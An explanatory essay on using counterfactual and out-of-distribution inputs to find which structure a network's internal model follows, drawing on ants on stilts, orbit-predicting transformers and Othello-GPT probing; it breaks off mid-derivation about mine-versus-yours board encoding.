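# Using counterfactual and out-of-distribution inputs to tell which structure a network's internal model follows

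## How one internal structure can match several things at once

An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs through intermediate numbers called activations, and training adjusts the network until its outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers often find patterns in a trained network's activations that match patterns in the world. For example, inputs about neighbouring cities may produce similar activations, or a game-playing network's activations may line up with the positions of the pieces. Such a match does not establish that the network has an internal model of the cities or the board, because the same activations usually also match other things that vary with the cities or the board in the training data. Experimenters use counterfactual and out-of-distribution inputs to find out which of the matching structures the network's behaviour depends on. These inputs describe situations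 absent from the training data, some of them very unlikely to occur, in which the structures no longer vary together.

The method does not need a neural network, or even a computer. A clear example comes from zoology.

### Ants on stilts

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* forage on North African salt pans with almost no landmarks. An ant wanders out on a winding path, finds food and walks home in a nearly straight line. These excursions can reach 1,200 metres, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, a review of the ants' navigation. The ant finds its way back by path integration, combining the direction and length of each stretch of its walk into a running estimate of where the nest lies. It gets direction mainly from the position of the sun and the polarisation of skylight. How it measures length was unclear for a long time.

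Watching an ant walk on normal legs reveals little about how it measures distance, because nearly everything it could use as a measure increases together. A longer walk takes more steps, time and energy, and moves more ground past the ant's eyes. In earlier experiments, ants carrying heavy loads still judged distance well, which counted against energy. So did ants walking in darkness or with the lower halves of their eyes covered, so the moving image of the ground could play only a small role. The idea that ants count their steps, or add up something like steps, dated from 1904, but nobody had tested it.

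In 2006 three zoologists at the universities of Ulm and Zürich tested it by altering the ants' legs. They trained ants to walk ten metres down a metal channel from the nest to a feeder. There they caught the ants, glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts, and cut the legs of others short, with 25 ants in each group. They gave each ant a piece of food to prompt it to head home, then set it down in a second channel parallel to the first. An ant that has walked the expected distance without finding its nest turns around and paces back and forth around the spot where it expects the nest to be. The middle of that search shows how far the ant had walked when its internal gauge registered the expected distance.

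| Legs | Mean stride | Median search point, legs altered at the feeder | Median search point, both trips on altered legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 14.8 mm | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Unaltered | 13.0 mm | 10.20 m | (no alteration) |
| Stumps | 8.6 mm | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The ants all walked out from the nest on normal legs. On the way home, ants on stilts went about five metres too far, and ants on stumps fell more than four metres short. This is what would happen if an ant took the same number of strides home as it took on the way out, because longer strides would carry it past the nest and shorter ones would not get it there.

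The last column of the table shows the control. The experimenters put the altered ants back into the nest and waited for them to return to the feeder on a later day, still on their stilts or stumps. These ants had also made the outward trip on altered legs, and they searched in nearly the right place. Their search points did not differ significantly from one another or from those of unaltered ants. The earlier errors in estimating distance therefore came from a change of stride between the outward trip and the trip home, not from the glue or the amputation itself.

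The results from the ants on stilts also rule out the idea that the ants time their walk. At the speeds the experimenters recorded, an ant that walked home for as long as it had walked out would have stopped after about 9.4 metres on stilts, which slowed it slightly, and about 4.5 metres on stumps. The results from the ants on stumps fit either account tolerably well, so only those from the ants on stilts distinguish the two.

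### Structural correspondence and why it is cheap

The ant's tally, whatever its physical form, corresponds to both steps and distance when the ant walks on normal legs. A structural correspondence is a mapping from internal states to things outside the system (usually a network here) that preserves a pattern of relations among those states. Let V be a relation among internal states and H a relation among outside things. A function f from the states to the things is a structural correspondence if, for any two states v₁ and v₂, V holds between them exactly when H holds between f(v₁) and f(v₂).

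On a road map, two dots are closer together when the towns they represent are closer together on the ground. The two matching relations can also be of different kinds. In the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain important for navigation, individual cells fire when the animal is at a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. Activation between cells then corresponds to nearness between places, although the cells are not arranged like a map in the tissue.

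Suppose a road climbs from a harbour past three buildings, which stand one, two and three kilometres from the harbour at altitudes of 100, 200 and 300 metres. A network that has learned about the buildings has an internal number that is 0.2 for the lowest building, 0.5 for the middle one and 0.8 for the highest. The order of these numbers matches the order of the buildings' distances from the harbour and the order of their altitudes equally well. Distance and altitude are therefore both candidate targets, meaning structures that the internal states might be about, and neither the numbers nor their order favours one over the other.

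Worse, there is no limit to the number of such matches. Newman (1928) raised this point in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing of its qualities. Newman first defined "same structure" precisely. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that related members of one always go with related members of the other. For example, if you draw a dot for each person in a random crowd and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the crowd.

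Newman's objection follows from this definition. For any collection of objects, there are relations among them with any structure we like, provided the number of objects is right. So if we say only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we say almost nothing beyond how many things there are. For the network's three numbers, we could take three pebbles and define a relation that holds between the first and the second, the first and the third, and the second and the third, and between no other pairs. The pebbles would then match the network's states as well as the buildings do.

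Newman argued that structural claims can't be defended just by denying that relations made up by listing pairs are real. Once the objects have names, one can construct relations that are more than lists and still have whatever structure one wants. His example was the relation of having names from different alphabets. The defender must then claim that some relations are important and others trivial, but Newman saw no way to rank relations by importance when all one knows is which objects they connect. A claim about structure has content only when it concerns a definite relation that one can identify by other means. For a network, the obvious place to look is what the network does with its internal states.

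### Which correspondence does the work

The philosopher Nicholas Shea took this route in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014). Shea agrees that structural matches are too easy to find to determine what a state is about, and adds that a system often does not rely on a match even when it is obvious. Shea proposes that a correspondence counts towards what a state is about only if the system uses it.

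In Shea's later work, a correspondence between internal states and something outside the system is usable if it meets two conditions. Downstream computation, which turns the internal states into output, must respond systematically to the relation among those states, and the matching relation outside the system must matter for the tasks the system performs. The correspondence is in use when it directly explains how the system manages those tasks, without relying on another structure that happens to accompany it.

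In Shea's illustration, the pebbles on a London parade ground already corresponded in some way to the towns and rivers of India before the British surveyed the country. The survey was still worth the enormous effort because it gave people distances on paper that they could use to work out the distances on the ground that they cared about. Vervet monkeys' alarm calls have a correspondence that the monkeys don't use. They have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and one can rank the calls so that the ranking mirrors how high above the ground each predator usually is. But a monkey reacts only to the call it hears and never compares calls, so the ranking has no effect on what it does. By contrast, before a rat sets off, its place cells fire in sequences that follow possible routes, and on Shea's reading the rat takes a short route by choosing a short sequence. The relation between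 the cells therefore affects what the rat does, and this is useful because the relation corresponds to nearness between places.

The demand for a direct explanation matters most when candidate targets vary together. Suppose the links between a rat's place cells matched differences in light intensity slightly more accurately than they matched distances. Shea argues that light would still be the worse candidate, because it could help the rat reach its food only to the extent that brightness correlated with location. Accuracy of match is therefore not the criterion, but Shea does use it in a rough practical test, which is to make each candidate correspondence slightly better or worse and see which change most affects the system's chances of success.

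Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this account to language models (networks that learn to continue text) and divides it into two questions. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether downstream computation responds to the relation among the internal states. Suppose neurons differ slightly in hue, an example Williams takes from Shea, and the hues happen to line up with something in the animal's surroundings. This match would fail the test because nothing in the brain reacts to a neuron's colour. The second, success relevance, is whether the system does well at its task because, and to the degree that, its states match this particular outside structure. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's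 brain uses the distances between its own patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help it catch flies.

An exploited correspondence meets both conditions. Causal sensitivity alone is rarely enough to distinguish candidates that agree throughout training. If the network in the harbour town compares 0.2 with 0.5 to reach its answer, it is sensitive to the order of its states, whether that order stands for distance or altitude. Williams warns that a match with one structure can arise only because that structure resembles another, and that the match with the second may be what explains the behaviour.

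Success relevance depends on what the system's task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that for a while hardly anyone hears of it. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to give the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the training history to choose between these descriptions of the task, counting as success whatever the feedback in training rewarded. On this basis, Williams also sketches a test for language models that varies the match with the world and the match with word statistics separately.

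Artiga (2026) argues that, on any reading of structural representation, it is unclear whether the notion can play the role that recent theories assign to it. That dispute is about what makes an internal state a representation. How far an ant on stilts will walk, or what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs, depends on which correspondence drives the behaviour, and researchers can investigate that without settling whether the internal state counts as a representation.

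Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, propose that the same neural states can correspond to several things at once, and that a system can check these correspondences against each other for consistency. If so, it may be wrong to assume that only one structure matches, since the same states may sometimes match both distance and altitude. Ants, at least, estimate distance from more than one source. *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes two gauges, one that adds up strides and one that adds up the movement of the ground across the eye, which seem to have evolved independently.

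### Coinciding maps, separating inputs and recodings

A few definitions make the problem exact. A state map is a function that assigns to each input the state of a candidate target. For the harbour town, let A(x) be the distance of building x from the harbour in kilometres and B(x) its altitude in metres. Two state maps A and B coincide in training if there is one invertible function h such that

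B(x) = h(A(x)) for every training input x.

For the three buildings, h multiplies by 100. The same h must apply to every input, and it must be invertible so that one can go from A to B and back without loss.

Because of this equation, training feedback alone cannot determine whether a network ends up with A or B. Suppose a downstream computation g gives the right answers when it works from B. Then applying h and then g to A gives the same answers on every training example, so the errors and the feedback are identical. If a network ends up with one and not the other, there must be another reason, for instance that one is easier for that network to learn.

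A separating input is an input x* for which B(x*) differs from h(A(x*)). For example, the road might continue over the top of the hill to a fourth building on the far slope, four kilometres from the harbour and at an altitude of 200 metres. The old rule wrongly gives its altitude as 400 metres. For this building, the network's internal number should return to 0.5 if it follows altitude and rise above 0.8 if it follows distance.

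If B(x) = h(A(x)) holds for every possible input, not just those in training, then B is a recoding of A. For example, altitude in feet is a recoding of altitude in metres. No input can separate A from B, so there is no point in searching for one.

In the ant's case, the input is the whole trip out and part of the trip back. Let A be the number of strides the ant still has to take before the trip home has as many strides as the trip out, and let B be the distance it still has to cover. If every stride has length s, then B = s × A, so h multiplies the number of strides by s. A and B reach zero together, so an ant that stops when either reaches zero will stop at the nest.

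If the stride changes from s to s′ at the feeder, then after n strides out and m strides back, n − m strides remain, but the remaining distance is s × n − s′ × m. When no strides remain, at m = n, the remaining distance is (s − s′) × n. An outbound trip of 10 metres at 13.0 millimetres a stride takes about 769 strides. On stumps, with strides of 8.6 millimetres, the same number of strides covers about 6.6 metres and ends 3.4 metres short of the nest. On stilts, with strides of 14.8 millimetres, it covers about 11.4 metres and ends 1.4 metres past the nest. In the control, the stride is s′ on both trips, so the remaining distance is s′ × A and the two quantities coincide again under a new h.

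The real ants erred in the predicted directions but by more than this simple arithmetic predicts, searching at 5.75 metres on stumps and 15.30 metres on stilts. Part of the gap may come from walking speed, since faster ants take longer strides. The experimenters' correction for speed raised the prediction for stilts to 14.25 metres, but it assumes a pace that only the fastest ants on stilts came near. The next year they measured strides more carefully, and every altered group still searched farther from the true distance than its strides predicted, by about 17 per cent on average. They suggested that the ants' view of the ground might contribute, since the ground is closer to the eye on stumps and farther away on stilts. A stride-based gauge explains the pattern far better than its rivals do, but the ant may also use others. The search distances also don't show whether the gauge represents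 distance, which an ant on stilts would get wrong, or strides, which it would get right.

An input can rule out a candidate structure only if the candidates predict different behaviour on it. The stilts distinguish a measure of distance from a count of strides, but not a bare count from a sum that allows for the normal stride length at a given speed. Comparing ants at different speeds and loads does distinguish these two, and the results favour the sum. According to *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants*, the gauge takes in the length of the strides as well as their number. "Distance" is also ambiguous, because path length and horizontal distance are equal on flat ground. Experimenters separated them by training ants to walk over a row of artificial hills and then testing them on the flat. The ants searched at the horizontal distance, not at the longer distance they had walked. Wohlgemuth,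 Ronacher and Wehner (2002), in *Distance estimation in the third dimension in desert ants*, conclude that the ants must measure slopes and use them in the estimate.

Whether two structures can be told apart also depends on which inputs count as possible. If the length of an ant's stride could never vary, distance would be a recoding of stride count, and no experiment could show which one the ant follows. Gluing pig bristles to ants' legs as stilts lengthened their strides, which made it possible to test the two separately.

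Unlike many tests of networks, the stilt experiment keeps the internal count within the range where h has already been checked. The ant stops after about 769 strides, a count it also reaches on an ordinary ten-metre trip, so h already gives the distance that should go with it. If the experimenters had instead sent ants fifty metres out when they had only ever walked ten, they would have had to assume that h stays the same beyond the checked range. A failure at fifty metres could then mean either that the gauge follows something else or that it stops working over long distances.

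### Tools for telling targets apart

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property, such as a building's altitude, from a network's activations. When two targets coincide in training, a probe that can compute h can read either one from the same activations, so researchers can't tell from a high score on familiar inputs which target the network's internal model follows. They may be able to tell by testing the probe on inputs that separate the two targets.

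In an internal intervention, researchers change the activations directly and keep the input fixed. If the output changes, downstream computation depends causally on what they changed. To learn which external structure makes that dependence useful, they still have to compare the output with the result expected under each candidate structure.

Inputs that can separate the candidate structures come from three main sources. The first is a shifted distribution, where researchers draw test inputs from a different range or mixture than the training inputs, such as longer journeys or heavier planets. This test is often the easiest to set up but the hardest to interpret, because the old h may need to be extended to cover the new range.

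A synthetic world is an artificial domain, such as a board game or an invented country, whose true states and rules the experimenter controls. The experimenter knows A(x) and B(x) exactly and can choose in advance the inputs on which they differ.

Researchers can also edit a fact in the prompt, in further training data or in the network's weights, and check which other answers change. If a model uses the same internal map to answer questions about bridges and roads, teaching it that a town's only bridge is now two kilometres upstream should also change the route it gives to the station.

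## Does a predictor of planetary orbits follow ellipses or forces?

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the path of each planet as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses with a force that pulls the planet towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. A network that predicts where a planet will go next could rely on either description, and its predictions for ordinary orbits would be the same.

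A Keplerian predictor fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and moves the planet along it, faster when it is nearer the sun. A Newtonian predictor starts from the planet's current position and velocity. It calculates the planet's acceleration towards the sun, GM/r², where r is the distance between them, M the sun's mass and G the gravitational constant. It then uses the acceleration to update the velocity, uses the velocity to update the position, and repeats. For a light planet that only the sun pulls on, Newton's law produces exactly Kepler's ellipses, so the two predictors always make the same predictions.

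Once GM is known, position and velocity at a single moment fix the whole ellipse. Its semi-major axis a, which is half the longest diameter, follows from the distance r and the speed v:

1/a = 2/r − v²/GM.

As the planet falls towards the sun, its distance r shrinks and its speed v grows so that the semi-major axis a stays constant. One can therefore convert position and velocity to the ellipse and the planet's place on it, and back, without losing information. These two state maps coincide on every undisturbed orbit.

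Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's period to the size of its orbit, also can't show whether a predictor follows ellipses or forces, because it holds under both. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network whose internal frequencies scale as orbit size to the power −1.4991, close to the law's −1.5. The network has learned a real regularity, but we would expect either kind of predictor to learn it.

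### Accurate orbits, poor forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The network received the x and y coordinates of these bodies every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half, and learned to predict the next entry in the sequence. They generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time, and left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet in the training data stayed on its ellipse.

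The network had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens (units of input). Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position on new solar systems. Its mean squared error a hundred steps ahead was about 0.00004, compared with 0.04 for guessing that each planet stays at its last position.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it further to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the positions and had the network predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. A simple comparison method did well with the same labels. It had access to the true masses, relative positions and velocities, and based each prediction on the two most similar labelled states.

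To find out what law the predictions followed, the experimenters fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, using about 10,000 systems. They then took five random samples of its predictions, which they called galaxies, and ran a symbolic regression on each. Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

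| Sample | Formula that best summarised the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The comparison method produced Newton's law in every sample. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample.

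That conclusion goes further than the table supports. All five formulas summarise the output of one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function of its input. If that function has no short formula in terms of masses and distance, a search limited to short formulas will fit chance patterns that differ from sample to sample. The table is good evidence that the fine-tuned network does not follow Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that it switches between laws.

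The comparison was also uneven. A light planet moves the same way whatever its mass, so its positions reveal almost nothing about its mass, but the comparison method had the masses as input. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where the heavier body moves noticeably and the two motions together reveal both masses. The resulting formula was m₁/exp(r), which falls with distance but is still wrong, so missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

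### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that one can calculate from a planet's state. Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency towards some functions over others when a few examples leave many functions open. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test reads nothing from the activations. It starts from a state map φ that the experimenter wants to test. When there are finitely many states, it works as follows:

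1. Give each state a label, 0 or 1, at random, and label a small set of inputs according to their states.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on these examples.
3. Record what the copy predicts for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels. Vafa and colleagues used 100 sets of 100 examples.
5. Across all copies, compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

Let m_D(x) be the prediction for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D. Let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and let E stand for the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. The first measure is the inductive bias towards respecting state:

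R-IB = E( 1[m_D(X) = m_D(X′)] given φ(X) = φ(X′) ).

This is how often two inputs in the same state receive the same prediction. The second measure is the inductive bias towards distinguishing state:

D-IB = 1 − E( 1[m_D(X) = m_D(X′)] given φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) ).

This is how often two inputs in different states receive different predictions.

Suppose inputs 1 and 2 share one state, inputs 3 and 4 share another, and three fine-tuned copies label the four inputs 0011, 1100 and 1011. Two pairs of distinct inputs share a state, which gives six comparisons across the three copies. The labels agree in all but one, inputs 1 and 2 in the third copy, so R-IB is 5/6, or 0.83. Four pairs have different states, which gives twelve comparisons. The labels agree in only two, inputs 1 and 3 and inputs 1 and 4, both in the third copy, so D-IB is 1 − 2/12, which is also 0.83.

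Both measures are necessary because a network that predicts 0 for everything has a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0. Random labelling gives two different states the same label about half the time, so even a perfect learner has a raw D-IB below 1. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 means perfect. They applied both measures to the board game Othello and other domains.

A planet has infinitely many possible states, so the experimenters tested whether states and predictions were similar rather than equal. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the network, each on a different linear function of the state, and measured how close the copies' predictions for one input were to their predictions for another. They compared the results with those of an oracle, a model that fits the same functions from the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits with very different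 states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly identical states.

This counts against the network generalising from Newton's state, but it doesn't favour Kepler. The finite measures depend only on which inputs share a state, so recoding the states doesn't change them. But in the orbit version, which states count as similar for the oracle depends on positions, velocities and masses, so a network that tracked ellipses could hold the same information in another form and still score poorly.

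### Does fine-tuning show what the network computed before?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it gives only indirect evidence of what the network relied on beforehand. A network might calculate forces to predict positions but represent them in a form that a new output can't easily use. A network that never calculated forces might learn to do so from the new labels.

Vafa and colleagues accept that their method concerns how a network learns and does not reveal what its fixed activations encode. They prefer it because people use such networks mostly by adapting them to new tasks, and because an ordinary probe can't tell which of several readable state maps a network uses. These are good reasons to care about the result. But an exploited correspondence explains success at the original task, and fine-tuning replaces the downstream computation that performed that task.

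In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) give evidence that fine-tuning a network can bring out information about forces that a linear readout of the frozen network misses. They trained transformers on 100,000 single-planet systems, some with an extra training signal or a changed design. When they froze several of the networks and trained a linear readout of the planet's acceleration, it failed almost completely, with a normalised error of about 0.99, where always guessing zero gives 1. They then fine-tuned whole networks on 25 force labels per orbit. One network whose readout had failed now predicted force directions for Earth's orbit with an average cosine of 0.86 to the true directions (1 is perfect agreement). They chose Earth as an illustration after seeing the results, and the average over eight planets and two time intervals was lower, at 0.54.

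Their results also show that a network can forecast orbits well without learning forces well. A network with an added component that calculates with the relative positions and motions of the bodies predicted orbits far better than the plain network, with a mean squared error of 0.06 against 1.08. After fine-tuning, however, its force vectors were worse, with an average cosine of 0.25 against 0.34. A poor force score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about how a network predicts orbits.

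### Tokens, noise and context length

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in how the network receives its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. A network starts training with a random list of numbers for each token, so neighbouring bins are at first as unrelated as distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which bins lie next to each other.

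Liu and colleagues tested how well the trained network released by Vafa and colleagues represented coordinates by fitting a linear probe to its token representations. The probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is too imprecise for a force that depends on the exact distance. When they plotted a circular orbit using the recovered coordinates, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

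In smaller experiments on sine waves, they varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The shortfall in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Increasing the number of bins made the map worse, but training on more data improved it. With ten times as many bins, the network needed more than ten times as much data to produce a map of the same quality.

An alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well, which Liu and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors. To predict many steps ahead, the network must use its own predictions as input, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect input. With a suitable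 amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins at every training set size they tried.

Accurate coordinates still didn't produce a Newtonian predictor. The result depended instead on the context length, the number of past positions that the network can use. Two are enough to apply Newton's law, because two successive positions give the planet's current position and, approximately, its velocity. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and probed them for two groups of quantities. The Newtonian group was the size of the force and its two components. The Keplerian group was half the ellipse's long diameter, half its short diameter, and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach to the sun and grows as the ellipse becomes more elongated.

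| Past positions available | Fit of probes for force (R²) | Fit of probes for the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The scores changed steadily with context length between these extremes. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context leads to a Newtonian model and a long one to a Keplerian model. The long-context networks also predicted better, which they attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise than the local force. On their account, choosing between these networks by accuracy alone would mean picking the Keplerian one.

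These striking numbers come only from probes. Even the weaker target in each row scores about 0.9. Both targets can be computed from two exact positions in these data because GM is 1 in every orbit, so the force depends only on position and the formula for a uses only distance and speed. Liu and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the predictions changed accordingly, so they have not shown that the later computation uses the quantity that the probes recover better.

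Their remedy also doesn't carry over directly to the original data. There the stars range from half to five times the mass of the sun, so even a Newtonian predictor would need more than two positions to work out GM, which sets how strongly the star pulls. The bins are also coarse, each about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from Earth to the sun). A planet 40 units from a star like the sun moves about 0.019 units in a week, little more than one bin, so two successive tokens give only a very rough idea of its speed.

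### A planet kicked off its ellipse

A test that leaves the weights alone would have to change the orbit so that Kepler's and Newton's predictors give different predictions, and a sudden kick does this. In units where GM = 1, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at speed 1. After many orbits, a forward push along its path raises its speed to 1.1.

At the moment of the kick the distance is still 1, so Newton's law gives

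1/a = 2/1 − 1.1²/1 = 0.79,

and a is about 1.266. The planet is moving at right angles to the line from the sun, and faster than a circular orbit requires, so this is the closest point of its new orbit. The long diameter is 2a, or about 2.53, which puts the farthest point at a distance of 2.53 − 1 = 1.53. The planet gets there after about 4.5 units of time. A predictor that continues the old ellipse, here a circle, keeps the planet at distance 1.

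*Identifiable Uniqueness of Impulsively Forced, Inert, and Stabilized Body Trajectories* (2026) gives a first-order formula for such impulses, in which the semi-major axis a grows by 2a²/GM times the product of speed and kick. Here the increase is 0.2, which puts the farthest point at 1.4. The formula gets the direction of the change right, but a ten per cent kick is too large for the approximation to be accurate.

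The kick also exposes a predictor that uses the wrong force. On a perfect circle, gravity is indistinguishable from a spring that pulls harder the farther it stretches. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) gives a short proof based on the fact that the distance never changes, so the orbit doesn't show how the pull varies with distance. After the kick, a planet on a spring would reach a distance of only 1.1. The elongated orbits in Vafa and Liu's training data are already evidence against a spring, but a network trained only on circles could follow either force.

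Like the stilts in the ant experiment, the kick creates a new combination of familiar parts. The new orbit has a semi-major axis of 1.27 and an eccentricity (a measure of elongation) of 0.21, both within the ranges Liu and colleagues used for training (0.5 to 2 for the axis and 0 to 0.8 for eccentricity). Only the change from one orbit to the other is unfamiliar, so a wrong prediction can't be due to an unfamiliar orbit size or shape.

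The kick can distinguish an ellipse fitted to a long history from a calculation based on the current state. It can't distinguish a force calculation from an ellipse recalculated from the latest position and velocity, because that ellipse is a recoding of the current state and changes with the kick just as Newton's law requires. The test is therefore of little use for the networks with a context length of two. Once both positions in the context come from after the kick, the input no longer contains the old circle, so the network can't continue it whatever it calculates. The networks with a context length of 100 could either continue the old circle or follow the new orbit.

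An experimenter would also have to choose how many positions to supply after the kick. The network receives only positions, so it needs at least one new position to detect the change of speed. In the data of Liu and colleagues, successive positions are 0.2 time units apart. One step after the kick, the planet is only about 0.02 from where it would have been without the kick, and the gap takes about five steps to reach 0.1. In their demonstration, the network forecast most accurately when its training input contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A network trained that way might treat the displacement in the first few steps after a kick as noise and stay on the old circle, even if it normally calculates forces. It would be better to supply one new position, then two, and so on, and to compare networks trained with and without noise. A prediction based on a fit to a long run of positions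 should move gradually towards the new orbit as new positions outnumber old ones.

No published experiment appears to have changed a planet's velocity in mid-orbit and tested whether a trained orbit predictor gets the new path right. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would make accurate predictions far outside its training data and a Keplerian one would not, but they did not test this. The nearest analogue is in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026), which compares a spring-like force with gravity. The two forces agree on a circle of radius 1, and the paper calculates how a body moves under each from other starting states. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) has a related test for networks that generate video of swinging pendulums. When a number supplied with the image gave the wrong length for the pendulum, the period of the swing matched the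 length shown in the image.

Christou and colleagues tested their orbit predictors on more elongated orbits and on heavier stars. Because they changed each orbit from its beginning, its past positions all lie on one ellipse, and the two predictors still agree. They also added a second planet that exerted no pull on the first. The first planet's path should stay the same under both Kepler's and Newton's laws, yet the plain network's mean squared error for that planet rose from 5.5 to 197. The network had trained only on systems with a single planet. It could fail in the same way on a kicked planet, predicting a path that fits neither the old circle nor the new ellipse.

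## Does a network trained on Othello follow the board or the legal moves?

Othello is a two-player board game played on an eight-by-eight grid. It starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move must pass, and the game ends when neither player can move.

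Because Othello is a synthetic world, researchers can change one square in a network's internal state and work out exactly how its next prediction should change. A network that has learned the game might represent each disc by its color or by whether it belongs to the player to move or the opponent. It might also represent the whole board, or only as much as it needs to determine which moves are legal.

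### Editing the board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game only as a list of the squares played, with no information about the grid, the colours or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent before. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when they chose one of the four possible first moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data.

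To find out whether the activations contained the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, while probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7 per cent at the best layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of hidden-layer probe was wrong on about 26 per cent, so the probes were not just working out the board themselves from traces of the moves.

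They then tested whether the network used what the probes had read. Each test changed one square:

1. Run the network on an unfinished game up to a middle layer.
2. Adjust the activations for the latest move in small steps until the probe reads the new board.
3. Let the next layer run, adjust again, and continue to the last layer.
4. Compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board.

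Li and colleagues counted a square as predicted if the network gave it a probability above 1/(2N), where N is the number of legal moves on the new board. That is half the probability each legal move would get if the network spread its prediction evenly among them. They counted each illegal square predicted and each legal square missed as an error. They ran 1,000 tests on boards that can occur in a game and 1,000 on boards that no legal game can reach.

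| Edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a game | 2.23 | 0.22 |
| Unreachable | 1.76 | 0.18 |

The unreachable boards are the more informative test because no sequence of moves leads to them. A network whose internal state only encoded the moves so far would have no state to match these boards, yet Othello-GPT still predicted nearly the right moves for them. Its later layers must therefore take something like separate squares as input and apply the rules to them.

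Li and colleagues also changed squares one at a time and recorded how much each change lowered the probability of the top prediction. The squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. This shows that downstream computation is sensitive to the state of those squares. Because the task is to predict legal moves, this sensitivity also explains the network's success. On the account from the first section, the network therefore exploits the correspondence with the board, at least for the squares that matter to the next move.

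### Black and white, or mine and yours

The linear probes had failed, so the network seemed to store the board in some complicated form. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found a simpler explanation after noticing neurons that became active on every other move. The network plays both sides, and Nanda suggested that it represents a disc as "mine" if the disc belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent.

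Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, confirmed this with linear probes on Li and colleagues' network. Probes that classified each square as mine, yours or empty were right on 99.6 per cent of squares at the best layer, while probes for black, white or empty reached only 75 per cent. About 47 per cent of squares are empty in an average position, so 75 per cent is little better than the 73 per cent or so that a probe would score by identifying every empty square and guessing the other squares' colours at random.

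A little algebra shows why a linear probe can read one description and not the other. Let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, and let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Then

m = s × c and c = s × m.

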